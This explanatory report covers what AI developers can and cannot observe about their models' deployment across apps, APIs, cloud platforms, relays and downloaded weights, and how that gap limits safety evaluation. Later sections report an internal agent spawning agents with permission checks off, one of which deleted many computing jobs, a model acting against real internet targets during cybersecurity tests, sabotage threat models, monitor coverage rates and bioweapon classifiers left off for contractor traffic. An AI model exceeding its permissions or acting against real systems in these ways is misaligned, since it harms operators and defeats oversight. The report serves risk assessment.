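# Why AI developers cannot see where their models are used, and what that does to safety evaluation

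## What a developer can and cannot see when its model is used

A large language model is a program that answers requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carries out tasks on a computer. The company that trains a model, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, is its developer. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it for safety problems such as dangerous advice, deception of users or damage to the systems it works on. How much harm the model does after release depends heavily on how people use it, and the developer often knows little about that. Some people use the developer's own app. Many others use the model through a second company's product, which runs on a third company's computers, and some download a copy and run it themselves. Anyone who assesses the model's risks has to consider all of this use, including use the developer has no record of.

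Few organisations have the hardware and engineering staff to run a large model (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, *From Models to Services*, 2026), so most rent access to one. Their software sends requests to the model and receives its answers through an application programming interface (API). A wrapper is a product that passes its users' requests to a model in this way. The end user is the person or organisation whose purpose a request serves. When a request comes through a wrapper, the end user is not the account holder.

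### The path of one request

Suppose an associate at a law firm pastes a break clause from a client's lease into a legal-research product and asks whether the clause is enforceable. The product is built on Claude, Anthropic's model, which it accesses through Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock is a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that offers models from several developers. The law firm and the product are invented, but the data terms that follow are real.

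The associate knows the most. She knows who the client is, how much money depends on the lease, and whether she will use the answer as background or as the basis of a court filing. She types perhaps three sentences of this into the text box.

The company behind the wrapper knows which law firm pays it and, normally, which lawyer has logged in. Its software builds the text that the model will process, a step Zhou and colleagues call context assembly. The software joins the company's standing instructions to the user's question, and may add retrieved documents, stored conversation and the output of other tools. The result can run to many pages, of which the associate wrote a few lines, so even someone who has the complete text may struggle to tell what she wanted.

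AWS receives the assembled text, runs the model and sends back the answer. It knows the wrapper company as its customer, and it learns the associate's name only if the text contains it. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses, but ordinarily keeps prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. AWS automatically checks this stored text, and its staff may read what a classifier has flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS does not pass the stored text on to the model's developer.

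So Anthropic, which trained the model, receives neither the question nor the answer. It can learn about the exchange only from AWS or the wrapper company. These terms can change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June 2026 customers who wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock had to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS now describes that setting as a legacy one under which it shares nothing. The terms also differ between products with similar names. If the wrapper company had bought access through "Claude Platform on AWS" instead of Bedrock, the associate would notice no difference, but Anthropic itself would process the data, as its *API and data retention* sets out.

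The answer goes back through AWS to the wrapper, which displays it and may log whether she copied it. Usually there is no record of what she does next, whether she checks the answer against the case reports, pastes it into a letter of advice or closes the window.

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, model such arrangements as a directed graph, with models and datasets as nodes and an arrow wherever one depends on another. A participant at one node generally knows its direct suppliers, sometimes their suppliers, and little beyond. They focus on tracing a finished product back to the models and data that went into it, but the same difficulty seems to hold in the other direction. Anthropic has a contract with AWS, AWS with the wrapper company, and the wrapper company with the law firm, but the associate's purpose is further down the chain than the last of these contracts.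 Hopkins and colleagues also show that explanations of a model's output lose accuracy as they pass along a longer chain, which is some reason to be careful with second-hand reports of use as well.

Part of this division of knowledge is deliberate. Developers, hosts and providers each hold only partial information, according to earlier work cited in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards agency NIST. The review also notes a legal obstacle to pooling this information, because activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and privacy commitments to business customers may forbid sharing altogether. A law firm, for example, has good reason to insist on such commitments because it owes its clients a duty of confidentiality.

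### The deployment distribution

The associate's question is one small part of the model's deployment distribution, which is the full mix of users, tasks, inputs and settings in which people use the model after release, weighted by how often each occurs. Settings include everything that surrounds the request, such as the wrapper's standing instructions and the tools and files the model can reach. If two firms ask the same model the same question, one in a bare chat window and the other in a system that can send e-mail, those are different cases in the distribution.

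Any measure of how much of a model's use falls into each category depends on the unit counted. A coding agent, a model that works through a task by running commands and editing files, may make hundreds of tool calls in a single job. A handful of firms with busy agents could therefore account for more requests than a great many people who each ask one question a day, while making up a very small share of users. The mix of uses also changes over time, as new products appear and users find out what a more capable model can do.

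No developer is likely to know its full deployment distribution, and some say they lack basic facts about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a survey of what developers make public, reports that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, disclose that they do not receive information from the firms deploying their models about how intensively or for what purposes those firms use them. The index also found no company that publishes detailed statistics on how much its flagship model is used.

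### Four kinds of information

Telemetry is the data a developer receives about how its model is used. It can include the content of requests and answers, the identity of the end user, the links between requests, and what somebody did with an answer. A developer can have any of these without the rest.

A developer that receives the text of a conversation does not always keep it after the model responds. On its own API, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Anthropic by default retains no conversation content on its API, except for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model families, for which it requires retention for 30 days. Once a developer has deleted the text, it cannot go back to it when a new kind of failure is discovered.

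It is harder for a developer to see who is using its model. The account shows who pays, but the developer does not know the people behind a wrapper's account unless the wrapper company reports them. Anthropic lets a company create a profile for each end user of its product, or for each firm to which it resells access, and add details such as the country and type of entity. Anthropic's reference page *List User Profiles* makes clear that the company supplies this information and Anthropic does not verify it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still applies to the end users of other firms' products and to the customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, many of whom Anthropic could not name.

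In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI recommends but does not require that a wrapper company attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a scrambled form of the user's name or e-mail address that stays the same every time, so OpenAI can see that one person sent forty requests in an evening without learning who the person is. If a customer leaves it out and OpenAI's systems detect suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI may suspend access for the whole organisation because it cannot single out the user responsible.

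Developers usually see least of what happens to an answer after the model gives it. If the model writes a letter of advice, for example, the developer receives no information about what happened next. Work by agents is a partial exception. When the model proposes a command, the customer's software runs it and sends the result back as part of the next request, so the developer may learn whether the command worked. Even then, the files and the machine belong to the customer, and several of Anthropic's tools, including those for running commands and editing text, operate entirely in the customer's environment.

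In some common arrangements, a developer has one of these kinds of information without another. A relay is a server that forwards many customers' requests through pooled accounts, so the model's developer receives the content but does not know who the user is. Under zero data retention, which business customers can request, Anthropic knows who the customer is but stores no prompts or responses after returning the answer, although it may keep material that its automated safety systems flag. OpenAI distinguishes customer content from "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics and billing records, so it can still have a record of how much a customer uses its models when it does not keep the customer's text.

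When someone runs a model from downloaded weights, the numerical files that make it up, the developer cannot see who is using it or what they send and receive, because the requests never reach the developer's systems. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that the current ecosystem has no way to trace published model files to where they are used. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one copy may serve a single hobbyist or a product with a million customers.

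### What safety evaluation needs the information for

The most immediate need is for realistic tests. Evaluators tend to write tasks out precisely, while people at work often do not. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of AI agents in small and medium-sized firms, found that whether an agent followed its instructions depended far less on the choice of model than on a configuration decision the firm had probably not made consciously. It concludes that a model's good behaviour in a vendor's test gives a firm very little evidence of how the model will behave for someone who describes the job in one sentence. The result may not hold for large firms with engineering teams, but it does mean that test-writers need content, specifically samples of real requests together with their settings.

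To estimate how often a failure will occur, evaluators also need to know the share of each kind of use in the deployment distribution, as well as having examples from it. To judge how bad a failure would be, they need to know who relied on the answer and how. If the model invents a court decision, the harm is slight when the associate looks the case up and finds nothing, and serious when she cites it to a judge, even though the text of the answer is identical in both cases.

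A developer often cannot detect misuse from a single request. A question about which of a company's servers face the public internet is routine. Two hundred such questions in one night, moving from one weakness to the next, could be preparation for an attack or the work of a security tester the company has hired. Linking the requests reveals the pattern, but the developer needs to know something about the user to tell an attacker from a tester.

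### Stress tests and estimates of frequency

Safety evaluations can look for the worst a model will do or estimate how often it will fail in ordinary use, and these aims are easily confused. Stress tests serve the first aim by putting the model in situations chosen for their difficulty or danger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, draws this distinction. It says that evaluations built from hard or adversarial prompts remain crucial for rare and severe failures, but that their inputs are deliberately unrepresentative, so the failure rate in such a test may bear little relation to the rate after release.

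The dependence on the deployment distribution is simple to write down. Divide all use into kinds, let *w*ᵢ be the share of requests that belong to kind *i*, and let *f*ᵢ be the rate at which the model fails on requests of that kind. The overall rate of failure is

*F* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes up a court decision in one of every 1,000 legal-research requests and one of every 100,000 other requests. If legal research is 1 per cent of use, the overall rate is about 2 failures per 100,000 requests. If it is 20 per cent, the rate is about 21, even though the model behaves the same way on each kind of request. A stress test in which the model invented a decision would give the same result in both cases, so it would not help anyone choose between the two figures.

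Estimates of frequency can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million would probably miss it, since the chance of including even one instance is only about one in ten. In its own experiments, OpenAI could not expect to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). At a hundred million messages a day, a failure at that limit would still happen 500 times daily. Evaluators have to search deliberately for anything rarer.

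Evaluators who run stress tests still need to know about deployment, because the worst outcome depends on what the model has access to. An evaluator who doesn't know that some wrapper lets the model file documents with a court is unlikely to test what happens when it files the wrong one. For a stress test, the evaluator only needs to know that the setting exists, whereas estimating how often failures occur also requires knowing what share of the model's use the setting accounts for.

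A developer may be unable to observe that share. Visible traffic is the use whose content the developer can sample for evaluation, and all other use is hidden traffic. For their main forecasts, Williams and colleagues sampled conversations in OpenAI's ChatGPT app from users who allow the company to use their data for improving models. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, so they present their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. A legal-research product built on the API would contribute nothing to such a sample, however many lawyers used it. In the invented example, a developer whose visible traffic was 1 per cent legal research would forecast 2 failures per 100,000 requests, and could not tell from that traffic alone if the true figure were 21.

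## Listing every route to users and what each one shows

An assessor's first task is to list every route by which requests reach the model. The developer's own apps, its API and the large cloud platforms are easy to remember. Other firms' products, private installations and downloaded copies take more work to trace. The list must also include people who use the model on the developer's behalf, such as employees, contractors and outside testers. If a route is missing, every later estimate omits its share of use, and nobody thinks to check whether the usual safeguards run on it.

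Each entry in the list needs more detail than a model's name. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on ai.rud.is. Anthropic sells Fable 5 generally, with a broad set of safety classifiers, which are automated systems that label or block dangerous requests and answers. It offers Mythos 5 by invitation, with classifiers that block less. OpenAI also varies access within its own products. In its programme for cybersecurity specialists, each approval covers one person or service, in one workspace or API project, for one model and one product, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

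Each entry should record who runs the computers, which version of the model they run, which safeguards are active, and what data the developer receives. It should also give the date it was last checked, since the terms for Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock changed during 2026.

The table below shows what a model's developer can normally learn on each route. The two API rows follow OpenAI's published terms, and the Bedrock row follows AWS's. The other rows show what the developer could learn on that route, though an individual contract may allow less.

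| Route | Content of requests and answers | Who the end user is | Links between requests | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Usually kept | Account details only | Yes, within an account | Little beyond follow-up messages |
| Personal account used for work | Usually kept | The person, without employer or occupation | Yes, but not with the employer's own tools | Little beyond follow-up messages |
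| Business subscription | Depends on the contract | The employer and its staff accounts | Yes, within an account | Little |
| Direct API, customer's own staff | Kept up to 30 days by default, or excluded from logs by agreement | The customer, and staff who log in directly | By account and project | Results of commands, in agent work |
| Wrapper on the direct API | Same as above | The wrapper company only, unless it passes on an identifier | By end user, if there is an identifier | Results of commands, in agent work |
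| Amazon Bedrock | AWS may keep it, depending on the model, and does not pass it on | Known to AWS's customer at most | None for the developer | None |
| Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry | Depends on the platform's terms for that model | Usually the platform's customer at most | Depends on the same terms | Usually none |
| Private or classified installation | Usually none | The institution | Usually none | What the institution reports |
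| Downloaded weights | None | None | None | Public reports and published derivatives |
| Contractors who rate answers | Kept on the developer's platform | The vendor, and whatever the vendor passes on | Possible by worker | The contractor's ratings |
| Outside testers | Often held by the tester | The testing organisation | Often held by the tester | The tester's findings |
| Developer's employees | Logged for most use | Yes | Yes | Often, because the work is on company systems |

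Evaluators may not be free to use content even when someone holds it. For example, OpenAI keeps API prompts to enforce its usage policies but does not train on them unless the customer opts in. Williams and colleagues left the API out of their forecasts.

### The developer's own apps

Consumer apps give a developer its fullest record of how people use its models. The developer has the text, the account and the order of a person's conversations, and can see when someone rephrases a question after a poor answer. It may still need users' permission to evaluate these records, and people who refuse may well have more sensitive things to ask about.

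When an employer buys business subscriptions, the developer learns the employer's name but may lose the right to sample the conversations. If a law firm moved 200 lawyers from personal accounts to a subscription that barred sampling, the developer would see less legal work even if the lawyers kept asking the same questions. A developer that tracked only the conversations it could see could mistake this change for a fall in demand for legal research.

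### Personal accounts used for work

The associate from the earlier example might be working at home and find her firm's research product slow. She pastes the break clause into the chatbot account she normally uses for recipes and travel plans. The developer normally keeps the text, and evaluators can sample it if her settings permit. In this respect, the developer sees more of her legal work than it would through the firm's product.

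It sees much less of her situation. The account shows an e-mail address and perhaps a payment card, but not that she is a lawyer, that her firm owes a duty to a client, or that a partner will sign the letter she is drafting. Her wording may hint at her profession, but a shopkeeper worried about his own lease could paste in the same clause. An evaluator who sorts conversations by topic would group the two together. If the model invents a court decision, the shopkeeper may negotiate with false confidence, while the associate may cite it to a judge, and the evaluator has to guess which of these harms to count.

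Misuse is also harder to judge when the developer cannot see who a user works for. Suppose a security tester sends two hundred requests in one night while examining a client's servers. If she uses her company's account, the developer can at least see that it belongs to a security company, but from her personal account the requests look like a lone attacker's. The developer may block her, or it may learn to tolerate the pattern and let a real attacker through.

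Work done through personal accounts is probably unrepresentative of work in general. People tend to use their own accounts when their employer provides no AI tool, provides a poor one, or forbids AI use. They can also use these accounts only for tasks they can paste in by hand. An agent with access to a firm's whole document store has to run through an approved system, so its work would hardly appear. A developer that studied legal work only through personal accounts would see many short questions about single clauses and few reviews of a thousand contracts.

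This also raises a privacy problem. The associate decides whether the developer may use her conversations, but the lease is her client's, and neither the client nor the firm has agreed to that use. A developer could fill in the missing context by asking users for their employer and occupation, or by inferring both from the text, but it would then hold even more information about those users.

The developer cannot count these users because their accounts look like any others. Estimates have to come from surveying employees or monitoring office networks. Companies that sell tools for blocking unapproved AI often publish figures from their customers' networks. Those customers were probably more worried about unapproved AI than most firms, the seller benefits from an alarming number, and an office network does not carry what an employee types into a phone on a mobile connection. An independent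 survey with a published sample and questionnaire is a better starting point, although some employees will not admit to using AI tools their employer forbids.

The wording of the question matters as much as the sponsor. People can answer yes to "Have you ever used an AI tool that your employer did not provide?" if they tried a chatbot once, or if they used a tool that needs no account. The survey also counts people, whereas the deployment distribution usually counts requests. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, and half say they have used a personal account for work. In one month, 50 of them send ten requests on each of 20 working days, and the other 450 send one request each, for a total of 10,450. If the firm's approved product handles another 90,000, personal accounts carry about 10 per cent of the firm's requests, although 50 per cent of its staff have used one. A survey can support a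 figure for the inventory only if it asks how often people use tools their employer did not provide, and which products they use.

### The direct API and its many settings

A customer's settings can divide the direct API into several routes. OpenAI lets approved API customers exclude their prompts and answers from its abuse-monitoring logs, either for the whole organisation or for one project. A bank could therefore keep the content of its fraud project out of the logs while leaving that of its marketing project in. An inventory that lists the bank once, as a customer with default settings, would be wrong about the fraud project, which is the more sensitive of the two.

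What OpenAI stores also depends on the type of request. Under its default settings, requests to transcribe or translate speech leave nothing in the abuse-monitoring logs. Some other features, such as stored conversations, keep content until the customer deletes it, so that the customer's software can use it later.

Where a customer stores its data also affects what OpenAI can see. A customer that wants its data stored in a particular region outside the United States must first get approval for special data controls. For Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, it must choose between two controls that both keep prompts and answers out of the abuse-monitoring logs. For Europe, it can choose either of these or two others under which OpenAI may keep some content. Customers abroad do not have to ask for regional storage, but hospitals, banks and public bodies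 often have reason to. The API content that OpenAI keeps therefore probably over-represents American customers and work with looser data rules, and a larger sample from the same logs would not remove this bias.

### How a wrapper can identify its users

If a wrapper company attaches OpenAI's safety identifier to its requests, OpenAI can add up warning signs for each user. Without it, OpenAI can only add them up for the wrapper's entire account.

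When suspicious cybersecurity activity passes OpenAI's threshold for withdrawing access, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings, if the wrapper company has supplied user identifiers. Without them, one person's attempts to write attack software could cut off all 3,000 lawyers using a legal-research product, possibly for a week, since OpenAI mentions a seven-day period in its instructions for appeals.

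The identifier still helps when OpenAI does not keep the content. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer. If warning signs accumulate, it may restrict the identified user or the whole organisation, as it does with other customers.

OpenAI acknowledges that its systems are still being adjusted and may flag legitimate security work. Wrapper companies therefore have a practical reason to supply user identifiers, because without them a false alarm about one user would affect all of a company's users.

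A wrapper company may still decline to send user identifiers. It may have promised its customers not to share anything about individual users, and even a scrambled name can count as personal data under European law. OpenAI could also count the identifiers to learn how many active users the product has and how fast it is growing, which a company may not want to tell a supplier that sells competing products. Some products have no login, so they have no reliable way to identify the same user over time. Others run agents overnight for a whole department, so the software would have to name everyone in it or no one.

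The privacy protection also depends on how the wrapper company makes the identifier. If it uses a standard hash function, a calculation that always turns the same e-mail address into the same string, anyone with a list of addresses can run the same calculation and look for matches. OpenAI has the addresses of its own app's users, so in principle it could match some of the wrapper's users to their ChatGPT accounts. The wrapper company can prevent this by adding a secret value to the calculation or by giving each user a random number.

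An identifier supplies one of the four kinds of information, the links between requests. It doesn't show the user's occupation, employer or purpose. Someone who uses two wrappers that each assign random numbers as identifiers appears as two people. OpenAI also has to trust the wrapper company to apply the identifiers honestly. A business that wanted to hide its customers, such as an unauthorised reseller, could invent a new identifier for every request.

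### Cloud platforms and private installations

Anthropic receives no text from Bedrock. It can presumably estimate from the payments it receives how much customers use its models there, but it cannot tell from that total how much of the use is legal research.

Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which offer services equivalent to Bedrock, need their own entries. Even within Bedrock, the storage terms differ between Claude models. For each model on each platform, the assessor has to find out who operates the machines, whose classifiers run on the requests, whether anyone may read flagged text and whether any of it reaches the developer. The last two answers are usually in the platform's data terms. The assessor may have to ask directly about the first two, especially where a platform offers the same model under two similar product names.

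Private installations are even harder for developers to observe. A government department or a large company may run a model on machines it controls, and in classified settings those machines may have no connection to the developer. The developer knows which institution signed the contract and may know its stated purpose for the model. Beyond that, the developer relies on what the institution chooses to report.

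These users matter to the developers' own risk analyses. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers catastrophic risks from its models, Anthropic acknowledged that it knew less about how outsiders used Claude Opus 4.6 than about how its own staff did. It expected those outsiders to include major governments and, in some cases, other leading AI developers. Two of the eight routes to catastrophe it analysed involve these users. In one, a model sabotages research at another AI company, and in the other, it sabotages decisions within a government. This edition also assesses Claude Gov, a version for government customers, separately from the ordinary models.

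Anthropic's later judgement was consistent with this difference in knowledge. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) argued that a model acting against its developers' intentions was less likely to cause a catastrophe in outside use than in internal use. But it called such harm "somewhat likely" to be mitigated outside the company and "likely" to be mitigated inside it. An assessor should ask how much of the evidence for the first claim comes from outside use, and how much from the internal use that Anthropic can watch.

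### What developers can learn about downloaded models

A developer that publishes its model's weights gets no direct telemetry, but it can still find public evidence of use. Sites that host model files usually publish download counts, which can show that interest is rising or that one version has overtaken another. The counts are a poor guide to how much a model is used, partly because automated systems may download the same file every time they rebuild a product.

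The developer can learn somewhat more from derivatives, which are models that other people have made by training the original further or compressing it to run on smaller machines. Publishers often name the original model and describe what they changed. If two hundred people publish versions adapted to medical questions, the developer has good reason to test the model on such questions. If someone publishes a version with the safety training removed, the developer knows that anyone can use the model without it.

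Public code is a third source. A developer can search code-sharing sites for programs that load its model by name, and read what instructions those programs give the model and which tools they connect to it. This is some of the best public evidence about settings, but it doesn't show whether anyone runs the programs. It also leans heavily towards hobbyists, students and researchers, because companies tend to keep their product code private. The search misses anyone who renames the model file or removes its description.

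This evidence can show that a kind of use exists, which may be enough for a stress test. For example, an evaluator who finds a published program connecting the model to a pharmacy's ordering system can build a test around it without knowing how many pharmacies use it. But the evidence does not show what share of total use each kind makes up, so an accurate inventory would leave that figure blank.

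### Employees and outside testers

Developers know most about use inside their own companies, which is often where people use the newest models with the fewest restrictions. Even there, a company may monitor much less than it could. Anthropic runs two automated monitors over its employees' use and applies them at very different rates. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter commentary on the August document, gives the figures. One monitor, which reads only the model's output, covers all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software and 5 per cent of other such output that shows signs of tool use.

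The other monitor reads prompts as well. It covers 25 per cent of cases in which a common coding agent might take an action with a significant effect, 0.2 per cent of other internal API traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02 per cent of all traffic, though this last rate is inconsistent. Staff then review about 50 cases a week by hand.

These systems did not cover some internal use. ai.rud.is describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log, and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revised, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted many computing jobs, and Anthropic discovered the agents only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.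 The company could see the result of this use but not its content, the reverse of its position with most outside users. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since extended monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use with its most capable models.

Outside testers need their own entry because they often receive a model with reduced safeguards and run it on their own machines. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs a model acted against real targets on the internet, and Mythos 5 took most of these actions. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its August document. A developer can therefore depend on a tester to learn what happened in some of the riskiest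 uses of its model. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

### The route that Anthropic left out

The clearest example of a failed inventory also comes from Anthropic. Like other developers, it pays people to talk to its models and judge the answers, and it uses their judgements in training. These contractors work for outside vendors and reach the models through what Anthropic calls human feedback platforms. In May 2025 the company first deployed models with classifiers meant to stop anyone from getting help with biological weapons, but the classifiers did not run on any traffic from these platforms until April 2026.

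The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them, and Anthropic concluded that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the would-be weapon makers it worries about. It added that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example in red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses).

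Traffic from the platforms carried a flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use, and this one setting switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Nothing from this route therefore reached the people who review such cases. The logs would have shown no alarms from the contractors, just as they would have if the classifiers had been running and nobody had asked about weapons.

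Anthropic had published its February assessment while the gap was open. The assessment covered the company's activities as a whole and all its models, including those it ran only internally. It rated the risk that its models would help people make known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". Among the safeguards behind this rating, Anthropic listed the real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from them. The contractors were exempt in practice, but no one at Anthropic had vetted them. The company later wrote that the February assessment had not considered the human feedback platforms, which were also a route to its models, as a risk surface.

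Anthropic still had the transcripts when it discovered the gap, so it could review them. It had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that a person had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, but no clearly concerning misuse.

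This is fairly good evidence that the gap did little harm, although the handling of the red-teaming transcripts weakens it. According to Anthropic, a red-teaming job was a likely way for someone with bad intentions to get access, and that person's questions about weapons would have looked like ordinary work. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that the model had flagged in red-teaming exercises, staff left 348 unread. If 34 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 to find the relevant transcripts.

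Anthropic was also reassured because most of the conversations were short, and it holds that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. thezvi doubts the general argument, because someone stuck on one step might need only one good answer. The length of a conversation is also an imperfect guide to how much help a person received. Contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so many of them must have returned to the models repeatedly. To rule out slow misuse, a reviewer would need to group the transcripts by person and read each person's history in order.

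Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the risk in the real world. In August, it nevertheless revised its February rating for this type of weapon from very low to low. The August document also raised the rating for misalignment from very low to low, but because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The revision for weapons seems right even if no contractor did anything wrong, because the February rating relied on safeguards that did not apply to a large group of people. Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have other, similar problems it did not know about. On the same platforms, a few contractors had separately obtained a key to models outside their assigned work.

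The safer way to list routes is to start from the computers that run the model and account for every source of requests they receive, including those labelled internal. A list drawn up from memory or a product catalogue would probably have missed the contractors again, since no customer buys access through a feedback platform. The developer can then test each route with a harmless message that the classifiers should always block. If the message gets an answer, the blocking is off, and if no alarm appears in the log, the recording is off too. Either result would have exposed the gap on the human feedback platforms on the first day.

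## Resellers and relays that hide the end user

Many firms resell access to AI models with the developer's permission, as Amazon does through Bedrock. Routing services, which are also legitimate, give a customer one connection to models from many developers and publish where they send each request. Some companies run a gateway, which is their own server that passes staff requests to a model. A gateway also saves money by storing answers for reuse (Cimpanu, 2026, *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*). In all these cases the developer may not know who the end user is, but it knows which business to ask.

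The developer does not know to ask the operator of an unauthorised relay about end users, because the relay's pooled accounts look like those of ordinary customers.

A customer may struggle to tell a relay from a lawful reseller, since both sell a key and a web address. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA research centre in Germany, offers a usable test. It calls relays "shadow APIs" and counts a service as one if it sells indirect access to a proprietary model, bypasses the developer's regional limits, uses its own credentials instead of the customer's, and does not publish where requests go. By this test, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and the router OpenRouter are not relays, and neither is a gateway that uses the customer's own key. Legal identity is another clue, since anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs in the study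 and only one service had a valid company registration.

An inventory of access routes cannot cleanly separate relay traffic, because it arrives mixed with the traffic on other routes. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fraudulent accounts spread across the company's own API and the cloud platforms.

### Why people use relays

A relay gives each customer a separate key, so its operator can tell customers apart even though the developer cannot. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the latest version of the most common relay software includes user management, billing for each user and a tool for auditing prompts. Relay operators may therefore hold much of the telemetry that the developer lacks, but they have no reason to share it. Customers also have reason to worry about what operators hold.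 In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers that relays could expose private data and feed an illicit trade in it, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026).

Some people accept that risk because they cannot buy access directly where they are. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and OpenAI's API is not directly available from China, Russia or Iran. Others cannot use the payment methods a developer accepts, or do not want to show it an identity document.

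Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, compared relays' prices with the official ones and found median discounts of between 94.1 and 97.8 per cent at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, roughly $60. A reseller paying the list price would lose money at these rates. Markovic reports that the firms supplying accounts exploit promotional offers and possibly steal credentials, which partly explains the discounts. They may also be possible because some relays do not deliver the model they advertise.

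### What Team Cymru measured

In September 2026 the security company Team Cymru reported that it had confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data. The count later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 ran on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them. A sample of 100 servers mostly carried traffic from China to Western AI services, according to Cimpanu.

Markovic describes one cluster of relays on rented servers in the United States. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays in the cluster. Over eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4.

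This is good evidence that the market is large and that much of it serves China, but it does not show how many users there are. One address may represent a whole office, and one person may use several. The cluster's uploads come to as much as 3.5 gigabytes per address, or over 400 megabytes a day, which is far more than anyone types. Either many people shared each address or software did most of the sending. The rise from 10,867 relays to more than 80,000 may reflect better searching as well as growth, and some confirmed relays may have had few customers.

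The researchers saw no prompts or answers, so they could not tell what anyone was using the models for. Uploads to Anthropic were 58 times the size of downloads, which the researchers thought could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. Coding agents could produce a similar imbalance, because at each step an agent may send back the conversation so far, along with the files it has read, and receive one short command. Someone collecting answers to train another model would, if anything, want long ones, which would reduce the imbalance.

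Network data also cannot show which model replied. The 81 gigabytes sent directly to Anthropic are less than 1 per cent of the 14 terabytes that customers uploaded to the cluster. If the 17 relays belonged to that cluster, the destination of nearly all the rest is unknown. It may have gone to other developers, through further intermediaries, or to a cheaper model sold as a well-known one.

### Testing which model a relay supplies

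The CISPA study tested for such substitution. Zhang and colleagues chose three of the 17 services, partly for their popularity, and requested eight models from each. The models came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The study calls each of the 24 combinations of service and model an endpoint.

The researchers used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to identify the model behind each endpoint. It sends questions that different models answer differently, converts the answers into numbers, and reports the known model with the closest numbers as the match.

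Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but at an unusually large distance. Two services selling GPT-5 returned answers whose closest match was GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. In four cases, though, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised.

Errors in the method probably do not explain these results. The researchers also tested LLMmap on six endpoints they built themselves, three honest and three with a substitute model. It was right 96 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false positive on average.

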